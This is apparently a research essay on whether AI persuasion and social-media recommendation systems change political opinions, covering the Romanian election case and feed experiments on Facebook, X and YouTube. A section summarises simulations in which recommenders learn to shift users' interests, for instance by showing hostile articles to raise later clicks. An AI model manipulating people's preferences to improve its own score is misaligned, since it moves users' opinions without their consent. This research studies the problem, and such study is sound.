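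Declassified documents from the Romanian intelligence services described payments to influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The documents suggested Russian involvement but included no public proof that Moscow had directed the campaign. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop then reported that tax officials had traced money behind one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's.

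The court's ruling did not establish how many votes the promotion had changed, or how much of any effect came from AI rather than from paid influencers and TikTok's ranking of videos. Much of Georgescu's support may have come from voters who were already angry at the established parties and whom TikTok helped him reach.

If the allegations are right, the campaign would reach level 6 on the Breakout Scale because it led a court to cancel an election, whether it changed many votes or few. The belief that someone had manipulated the vote was enough to take away the result's legitimacy, so the affair's most certain effect was on a social fact, the election's standing.

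### Is the persuasion really missing?

Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, its effects would be visible by now. He accepts the laboratory evidence. A 2025 review of seven earlier studies found AI about as persuasive as humans on average, and newer models have since been more persuasive than experts. But although every campaign and intelligence agency can use this technology, he finds no election or online debate that it has clearly changed.

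His main evidence from the midterms is a comparison of the results with the polls. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads. He reasons that if the ads had worked, voters would have swung late to the Republicans and the polls would have partly missed it. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

That does not show that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows what the result would have been without them. Suppose the ads gained the Republicans one point. Without them, the Democrats would have beaten their polls by five points instead of four. A four-point miss is compatible with ads that worked a little, did nothing or put voters off. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will turn out, and the resulting errors can easily be larger than the effect of some advertising.

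The timing weakens the test further. If an ad persuaded someone in September and the effect lasted, an October poll would already have counted that person as a Republican voter. Only persuasion in the last days of the campaign would show up as a polling error.

The comparison makes very large effects unlikely. If AI ads had moved voters by ten points, an equally strong force would have had to push the other way to produce the actual result. Tadepalli also notes that the campaigns admitted to Poynter that the ads had not been very effective. The campaigns could not know how the election would have gone without the ads either, but they had good reason to look for signs that the ads had worked.

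The midterms were also a poor test of any kind of persuasion. Most of the prominent races were between a Democrat and a Republican, and even trained canvassers seldom change votes in such races. We can therefore learn little about AI in particular from a failure to change votes there. Primaries, ballot measures and nonpartisan local races would be fairer tests.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source, and their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold their views very strongly. A canvasser first has to get people to listen. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and he expects such bottlenecks to limit AI for the foreseeable future.

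The reply rates support Simon's view that getting voters' attention is hard. Kalla and Broockman's experiments suggest a further obstacle, because their canvassers had voters' full attention and still had no effect shortly before a general election. Simon allows for this, since he thinks changing a view is even harder than getting attention. A chatbot that got voters' attention would still have to overcome party loyalty. In the presidential experiment, chatbots had only a slight effect on it, and most of that effect faded.

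One reply to the sceptics is that campaigns have barely started using AI to persuade voters. FiftyPlusOne describes a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 59% of consultants used AI at work at least weekly, but most did not use it to create ads. Canvassing by AI text message was still an experiment in 2026. Campaigns may learn to write better opening messages, and a chatbot that voters already use and trust could reach them without unsolicited texts. This is a reasonable argument for expecting more from later elections, but anyone who makes it accepts that little has happened yet.

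Others reply that successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. Investigators find the operations that make mistakes, so the known cases may be less skilful than average. For example, a watchdog called the Midas Project uncovered hundreds of fake accounts that posted in favour of letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli, who mentions the case, doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but his examples would not include accounts skilful enough to avoid detection.

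Still, a covert operation, like a chatbot slanted by its owner, gets harder to hide as it reaches more people. It is therefore more plausible that an undetected operation has swayed a small local contest than a national election.

Low reply rates in text canvassing might be a simpler reason why effects go undetected. If a chatbot changed the votes of 5% of the people who replied to it, an impressive result by the standards of past campaigns, a reply rate of 1.7% would make the average effect on everyone it texted 0.085 percentage points. The 29 estimates behind the first row of Kalla and Broockman's table, combined, could not reliably detect an effect that small, and it would not be visible in any election result.

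A campaign could test its chatbot by waiting until people reply to its messages, then randomly connecting half of them to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that only gives voting dates and polling places. Surveying both groups after the election would isolate the effect on people who were willing to talk. The campaign would still have to account for the reply rate to estimate how many votes it had gained.

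## Do recommendation systems change political opinions?

Social media platforms already have the attention that political campaigns compete for. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month in the second half of 2020. The company's software chose which posts each of them saw first. If that choice affects opinions, a platform's owner could steer politics without writing any messages.

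Researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of people to test whether recommendation systems change political opinions. Several of these experiments detected no effect on political attitudes. Others found small effects, mostly between 0.03 and 0.15 standard deviations.

### How a platform ranks a feed

When someone opens an app, the recommendation system gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows and, on many platforms, from accounts they don't. For each post, it predicts how likely the person is to like it, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end, based largely on what they and similar people did before. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company chose, adds the results into a score and puts the highest-scoring post at the top.

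With only two kinds of response, the formula is:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and the system has two candidate posts. The numbers are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 2 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
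| An attack on a politician | 8% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Raising the reply weight from 2 to 5 puts the attack first instead of the photo, although neither the posts nor the user has changed. The order reverses at a weight of 3.

An owner with a political aim could choose the weights to suit it, or add a term to the formula that favours one party's posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe the common worry that ranking by predicted engagement selects for sensational and divisive posts. To test such worries, researchers often compare the usual feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first and uses no predictions. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so it isn't neutral either.

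### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, worked with outside academics on a set of experiments. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and the company could not block publication.

Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Andrew Guess works, reports a sample of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

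A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This left them knowing less about the news but had no other significant effect on what they thought or knew, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether seeing mostly posts from their own side makes people more extreme. For the median US user, like-minded friends, pages and groups supplied 50.4% of the feed, while sources from the opposite side supplied 14.7%. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. The researchers recruited 23,377 people and, for some of them, moved all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed for three months. Such posts then made up 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The posts that replaced them came more from neutral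 sources than from opposing ones.

Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of eight attitude measures, including belief in false claims, extremity of opinion and affective polarization (dislike of people in the other political camp, rather than disagreement about policy). They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, but not smaller ones.

Neil Malhotra, a member of the research team, told Stanford GSB that political attitudes change very slowly. He added that people who find their feed less engaging may turn to cable television or other websites, where they could see the same kind of material. Also, only 6.9% of the posts in the median user's feed concerned political or social issues.

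### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

The chronological-feed study used Facebook's normal feed as its baseline, but Facebook changed that feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election, some to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. They argue that readers of the original study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

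*Science* published the critique with a reply from the original researchers, Courthouse News reported. The researchers' 2023 article had already acknowledged that the results might have differed if Facebook had used another ranking system. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

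By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain nearly half of the difference between the feeds. Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content had a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. For every 100 such posts in the chronological feed, an equally long algorithmic feed would have had 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The ordinary algorithm would then have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than 41% less.

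The true correction could be larger or smaller. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the measures were in place for only part of the three months, and a surge of false election claims may have hidden some of the measures' effect. The critique is also more about what people saw than what they believed. It shows that the study compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook, but not that attitudes changed.

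Facebook has since changed much more. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) followed 40 US news organisations and found that reactions to their posts fell by about 78% over those years. The organisations did not post less, and reactions to pages for shops, sports leagues and other non-news accounts rose. This is strong evidence that a platform can decide how much news its users see. It also means that the 2020 experiments describe a feed Facebook stopped using long ago. The political scientist Kevin Munger made a similar complaint when the experiments' results came out in 2023, because TikTok had by then pushed the industry towards feeds that depend much less on whom people follow.

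### Moving hostile posts up and down

The 2020 experiments changed all or large parts of the feed. A more precise test is to move only the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X, without the company's help, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

Researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, who installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged any post with at least four of them. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

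Feeds stayed unchanged for three days, and then the treatment ran for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut the group's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts that agreed with the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

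Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Given the margins of error, the warming effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the cooling effect from about 0.2 to 4.8. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the United States.

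Of all the feed experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a feed can be used to steer opinion, because the researchers chose two directions in advance and opinion moved as intended in both. Few participants noticed the change. About 74% said the extension had no effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes the researchers had not made. A 23% increase in hostile posts shifted opinion at least as much as a 91% decrease, so an operator could not assume that doubling the change to a feed would double the effect.

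People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but there was no clear difference in emotions after the experiment ended. The researchers measured feelings towards the other party only up to the day after the treatment, so nobody knows how long that change lasted. Political posts as a whole attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not attract more than moderate ones, which is some evidence against the theory that ranking by engagement favours hostility within politics.

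Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, lasting six months, around the 2024 election. Their extension altered Facebook, X and Reddit for 9,386 people, using five alternative rankings. Some rankings promoted posts that a language model rated as constructive or appealing to both parties, and one added news from a balanced set of outlets. Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party less warmly.

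When Stray and colleagues analysed the five rankings separately, two had statistically significant effects, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. The estimates for the other three were in the same direction. The rankings did not detectably change support for political violence. They also did not detectably change knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds included extra news.

Six months of treatment therefore had no larger effect than one week did in the experiment on X. If the weekly effects had added up, the longer study should have found a much larger effect. The comparison is loose, since the rankings and measures differed and the week-long study recruited only people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds. The longer study could also change only what people saw in a desktop browser, and most people use social media on their phones. Still, the comparison provides no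 evidence that small effects build up.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Unlike the two browser experiments, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that a platform actually uses. The study relied on a setting that let X users choose between the company's algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

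At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, X's default. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and of switching it off for people who were used to it. The table shows both effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more use of X or more conservative views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
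|---|---|---|
| Use of X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Party loyalty and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off did not move opinions back. The effects of switching it off, shown in the right-hand column, could all be due to chance. The group that started with the algorithm on was about three times as large as the group that started with it off, so the researchers would very probably have noticed a reversal of the same size.

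The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in the feed from 14.6% to 17.1%, but the share of liberal posts only from 32% to 33%. It cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%, and posts from political activists filled some of the space. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so a slant like this can arise without an owner who wants it.

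The researchers attribute the one-way effect to people continuing to follow the accounts the algorithm introduces to them. Among those who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it. People who had used the algorithm for years were presumably already following such accounts, and they kept following them when the researchers switched it off.

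This would also explain why the chronological feed had so little effect on political opinions on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. The change may have come too late, after the algorithm had influenced whom people followed for years. An experiment that switches an algorithm off measures only the part of its influence that goes away within weeks.

New follows probably don't fully explain the shifts in opinion. The share of people who followed any conservative account was only 3.7 percentage points higher, while opinions shifted by around 5 to 7 points, so some people must have changed their minds because of the feed itself or because they already followed conservative accounts and added more. The two groups of users also differed before the experiment. Choosing the chronological feed takes some effort, and the users who had chosen it were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting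 for these differences did not change the result, but people who opt out of an algorithm may also react to it differently for reasons that data on age and education don't capture.

The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Party loyalty did not change measurably. The results offer little evidence that a platform owner could win over the other side, though they may offer some that an owner could harden supporters' views on particular issues.

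### Recommendations on a copy of YouTube

The best-known fear about video sites is that their recommendations gradually lead viewers to extreme content. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. They took the videos and the links between them from YouTube's own recommendations.

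In three of the experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four suggestions. A balanced system always offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to a sequence of videos that either stayed at the same level or became steadily more extreme.

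The slanted system changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but it had almost no effect on their opinions. The opening video did have some effect on the opinions of political moderates, so videos could persuade some people.

One reason may be that the two systems led to quite similar viewing. Someone who started with a video in favour of gun control and then picked four more at random would see an average of 2 more videos on that side under the balanced system and about 2.5 under the slanted one. Viewers who always chose their own side could do so under either system. Liu and colleagues say their results count against the idea that YouTube is radicalising people in large numbers, but they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible minority.

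### Paying people to follow political creators

If algorithms influence opinion partly through the accounts people follow, following different accounts should change people's opinions. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested this during the 2024 US election. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five left-leaning creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some of these creators mostly discussed politics, while others mostly made videos about subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally raised a policy issue. A comparison group followed creators who avoided politics, and a control group received no recommendations.

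A recommendation alone only modestly changed what people watched. The main results come from participants who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about their creators' non-political videos. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos by each creator.

Following either kind of left-leaning creator made people's policy views more liberal, by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with the group whose creators avoided politics. Those who followed the openly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. When participants chose causes to receive donations in January, both groups following left-leaning creators picked liberal causes over conservative ones more often, by about 10 percentage points. Neither kind of creator made people more likely to vote or protest.

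Part of the gap in policy views arose because the comparison group moved to the right. This group watched no political videos for the quizzes but, like the other quiz-takers, spent about 10% more time on social media. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the group saw more conservative content because there was more of it at the time. If so, merely getting people to use an app more can influence their politics, in a direction that depends on what is popular there.

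The creators who seldom discussed politics changed policy views about as much as the political creators did, with far fewer political videos. Viewers rated the less political creators as more trustworthy. To change opinions this way, a platform's owner would have to get users to follow particular creators for months, which cost up to $180 per person in the experiment. A platform can recommend accounts for free, but users can ignore the recommendations.

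### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side rest on years of experience, and neither changed in the 2020 studies or the test of X's own algorithm. Opinions on current events are less settled. In 2023, many X users had probably not made up their minds about the investigations into Trump. Piccardi and colleagues did change dislike of the other party, but they targeted the posts that express it, whereas a general change of feed removes some hostile posts and adds others.

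The platforms also differ in how much political content they carry, which limits what re-ranking can change. Politics made up about 7% of the median Facebook feed in 2020 and close to half of the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X.

Some of the results may not conflict. An effect of 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations, like those in the six-month study, would have been too small to detect in Nyhan and colleagues' study of like-minded sources. "No measurable effect" in 2020 and "a small effect" in 2026 could therefore both correctly describe the same influence. The largest effect in the X experiment, 0.12 standard deviations, is at the limit of what the like-minded-sources study could rule out.

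### What these experiments cannot detect

Most feed experiments test changes that researchers consider harmless or helpful. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, for ethical reasons. None of the experiments had a platform promote one candidate to millions of people before a vote, as an owner who wanted to program an election would. The test of X's own algorithm comes closest, but it took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

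Experiments also cannot measure effects that take many years, but comparisons of groups over time offer some evidence. Cunningham (2023) cites research showing that between 1996 and 2012, polarization in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, so social media is very unlikely to have been the main cause of that increase. But the data stop in 2012, before most of the feeds described here existed.

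Outside researchers also have limited access to platforms. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms constantly run large experiments and rarely disclose them. A company may know far more about how its ranking affects people than has been published. Independent researchers can build and test real feeds on open networks such as Bluesky, but results from one network may not hold on another, as the contrast between Facebook and X suggests.

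The most important limit is that an experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomized trials suit outcomes that each person experiences separately, but are a poor way to study society-wide outcomes such as polarization.

Suppose a new ranking shifts a person's opinion by 0.03 standard deviations through their own feed, and by another 0.05 if everyone else has it too, because their friends then share different posts. In an experiment on 10,000 of a platform's 100 million users, almost none of the participants' friends would have the new ranking. The researchers would measure a shift of 0.03, while giving everyone the new ranking would produce a shift of 0.08. If the second effect were −0.03 instead, giving everyone the new ranking would leave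 opinions unchanged, but the experiment would still measure 0.03.

Stray and colleagues expect the second effect to strengthen the first. They cite evidence that less polarized people share less polarizing posts, and they think politicians, journalists and other creators would adapt to whatever the new ranking rewards. Their experiment could not test this because 9,386 people are too few to make politicians change their messages.

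## How do feeds, politicians and AI systems react to one another?

A recommendation system creates feedback because it learns from what its users do, and what they do depends partly on what it has shown them. Politicians can see which of their posts spread, and they adjust too. Chatbots that search the web may repeat what politicians publish. These reactions can make a small effect on opinion grow or die out.

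### A bedtime reminder that increased late-night viewing

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get users to go to bed by promoting short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one clip appeared in the user's feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the clips.

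According to the researchers, the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that its estimate was wrong. The promoted clips supplied that evidence, and the system then recommended more videos like them.

Luo and colleagues infer from later changes in feeds and viewing that the software learned from people's reactions. The effect is surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Still, this is field evidence that a brief change to a feed can have lasting effects through such learning. The videos were entertainment, and nobody has published a comparable test with political content.

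### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that thinks a customer may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcome they predict. Merton's bank run worked the same way, but here a company keeps retraining its model on the results.

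In "Performative Prediction", θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. A model is performatively stable if no other model would make smaller errors on D(θ), so retraining it on that data changes nothing. A model is performatively optimal if its errors on D(θ) are smaller than the errors any other model would make on the data people would produce if that other model were in use.

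The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. The same mathematics can describe a video service, with invented numbers. Suppose 70% of a group would click on a political video if the service did nothing special. The service promotes videos that it expects people to click, which raises the real figure:

actual clicks = 70% + 0.2 × (predicted clicks − 50%)

When the model predicts 70%, the result is 74%. Retrained on that result, it predicts 74%, and the result is 74.8%. Further retraining moves the result to 74.96% and then closer to 75%. At 75%, the prediction matches the result, so the model is stable.

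The optimal model predicts an 83.3% chance of a click, although only 76.7% of people click. It still scores better because error is usually measured as the average squared difference between the prediction and what each person does, which also depends on how uncertain people's behaviour is. An event that happens 77% of the time is a little easier to predict than one that happens 75% of the time, so the average error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. The service therefore gains by making its users more predictable.

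Retraining is certain to settle if people do not react too strongly to the model. The condition is

ε < γ ÷ s

where ε is how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The number γ describes how sharply errors rise as the settings move away from the best ones, and s limits how abruptly that slope can change. (The paper writes β for s.) Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εs ÷ γ. In the video example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time.

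If ε is too large, retraining may never settle. For example, a forecast of victory might always keep enough supporters at home to cause a defeat, while a forecast of defeat might always bring out enough of them to win. A forecaster who learns from each result would then alternate between the two forecasts forever.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stable and optimal models are close together under Perdomo and colleagues' stricter assumptions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can also be far apart. Neither property measures whether users are better off. For example, a feed is stable if it has made people angry and correctly predicts their anger.

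### When small differences grow

A small model shows when this kind of feedback would drive people apart. Let q be a person's interest in conservative as opposed to liberal posts, from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of conservative posts in the feed. Suppose the feed exaggerates whatever the person already prefers:

p = q² ÷ (q² + (1 − q)²)

Someone with an interest of 0.6 gets a feed that is 69% conservative. In each round, the feed pulls the person's interest towards p with strength α, while older habits pull it back towards a starting point q0 with strength β:

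q(t+1) = q + α(p − q) + β(q0 − q)

Suppose q0 is 0.5 and the person starts at 0.52. The feed is then about 54% conservative, so it is twice as far from an even split as the person is. The feed pulls the person outwards by 0.02α, and habit pulls them back by 0.02β. The person's small distance from 0.5 grows if α is larger than β and shrinks to zero if β is larger.

| Round | Interest if α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | Interest if α = 0.1, β = 0.2 |
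|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 0.551 | 0.507 |
| 20 | 0.621 | 0.502 |
| 30 | 0.717 | 0.501 |
| Eventually | 0.789 | 0.500 |

In the first case the feed ends up 93% conservative. A second person who started at 0.48, almost the same position as the first, would end at 0.211 with a feed that is 93% liberal. The distance from an even split stops growing at ½√((α − β) ÷ (α + β)), so habit still limits how far people move.

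The result also depends on how much the feed exaggerates the person's interests. If the formula for p used cubes instead of squares, differences would grow whenever 2α exceeded β. If the feed matched the person's interests exactly, with p equal to q, differences would never grow.

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) analyses a closely related model, in which recommendations and a fixed prejudice both influence a user's opinion. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) reports that, in that earlier work, recommendations made opinions more extreme, which in turn increased engagement. Both papers are theoretical, so neither can establish how large α and β are for real people.

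The largest relevant experiment suggests that α is small. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform that replaced the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users and left it unchanged for 6 million. Over a month, users with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts. Their sharing of toxic posts fell by less, 20%, because they became more likely to share each one they saw. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes were the same in both groups, and the study could rule out differences of five percentage points or more.

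Kalra uses a model of users' behaviour to estimate that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 10% reduces sharing of them by only 1.6%. That number is not α itself, and the model assumes that people's tastes are fixed, so it could not detect a slow change in them. The random feed also reduced time on the platform by 35%, and the most affected users moved to other apps. A platform that stops personalising its feed may therefore lose the users it most wants to influence.

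The evidence on fading gives a rough idea of β. If about 40% of a chatbot's effect on opinion remains after a month, people return 60% of the way to their old view within a month. A feed would have to shift opinions faster than that to make differences in opinion grow, and no feed experiment has found an effect close to that size. But habits such as whom people follow fade far more slowly, as the experiment on X's own algorithm suggested, so runaway feedback is more plausible for what people see than for what they believe.

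### Software that could gain by changing its users

The video service's optimal model gained from making clicks easier to predict, though nobody had set that as a goal. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in general. A system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users' interests or driving away users who are hard to predict.

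They tested this in a simulation where users grew more interested in whatever the system recommended. With ordinary training, users' interests drifted somewhat. The researchers then trained 20 copies of the system side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further.

The goal was the same in both cases, but selection favoured copies whose earlier recommendations had made later clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built this drift into their invented world, so the result shows only that a change in training method can increase the drift.

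*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a political news feed. Its recommender used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each one, and its reward depended on clicks. The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side made users more attached to their own.

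With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and finally returned to left-wing ones, which they now clicked more often. This can increase total clicks. Suppose seven right-wing articles raise a user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. If the user clicks on right-wing articles 10% of the time, showing those seven instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks, but the next 15 left-wing articles gain about five.

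The system used this strategy on every simulated user except the centrist. But the strategy works only if hostile articles reliably backfire, and with real people they don't. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they kept the model of polarization simple to test whether the system would exploit a backfire effect if one existed.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to look for such behaviour before a company releases a system. The company would use past clicks to estimate how people's preferences would change under the new system. It would then compare this with the change expected under random recommendations, and penalise the system for large differences.

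In the simulation, a recommendation system trained by reinforcement learning pushed users with different tastes towards the same one. A system that considered only the next click did this less, and one trained with a penalty for changing users' tastes scored best on the study's measure. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to changes that users would welcome.

All three studies are simulations. Large platforms have adopted reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the incentive is real, but Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much recommendation systems manipulate preferences in practice. It is still a conjecture that any deployed system shifts people's politics to earn later clicks. If one did, it would be moving their opinions in a direction nobody had chosen.

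### How parties responded to Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that started interactions between people, which provided a natural test of whether politicians adapt to what a feed rewards. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the results, drawing on internal documents. The company's points system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30.

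Attacks attract comments. According to a Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. In the same report, Spanish parties said they used harsh attacks on opponents because they had learned that these got the most engagement.

These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have reason to blame an algorithm for their behaviour. Dominik Batorski, an analyst, checked the public record in Poland for a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Negative posts did become more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But of the two main parties, Civic Platform had already turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, though, and much of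 the parties' online fighting took place elsewhere.

Party posts in 12 countries were more negative and more dramatic in the 2019 European election campaign than in the 2014 one. The 2015 migrant crisis happened between the two campaigns, so the comparison does not show that Facebook alone caused the increase.

A comparison between platforms is somewhat better evidence. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US party pages, which found that by autumn 2018 engagement with Republican pages had risen on Facebook but not on Twitter. This difference makes a purely political cause less likely, but the researchers said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

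Some measurements therefore support the first link in this loop, in which ranking affects which posts spread, but none come from a randomised experiment. The second link, in which what spreads affects what parties post, is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly what parties told Facebook. The feed experiments suggest that a possible third link, from parties' posts to voters' attitudes, is weak.

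Facebook was also slow to fix its feed. Its data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared by long chains of users. The company removed it for civic and health information in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it noticeably reduced interactions. Facebook also cut the value of an angry reaction from five points to zero by October 2020. A year later, the head of social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party, which did well from emotional posts, had noticed little difference.

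Zuckerberg said the 2018 change would strengthen bonds between friends and family. Facebook had full control of the ranking formula and more data than anyone else, but did not foresee how publishers and parties would respond. Anyone trying to program public opinion through a feed would face the same problem, because people would adapt to the new rules.

### When politicians mistake engagement for public opinion

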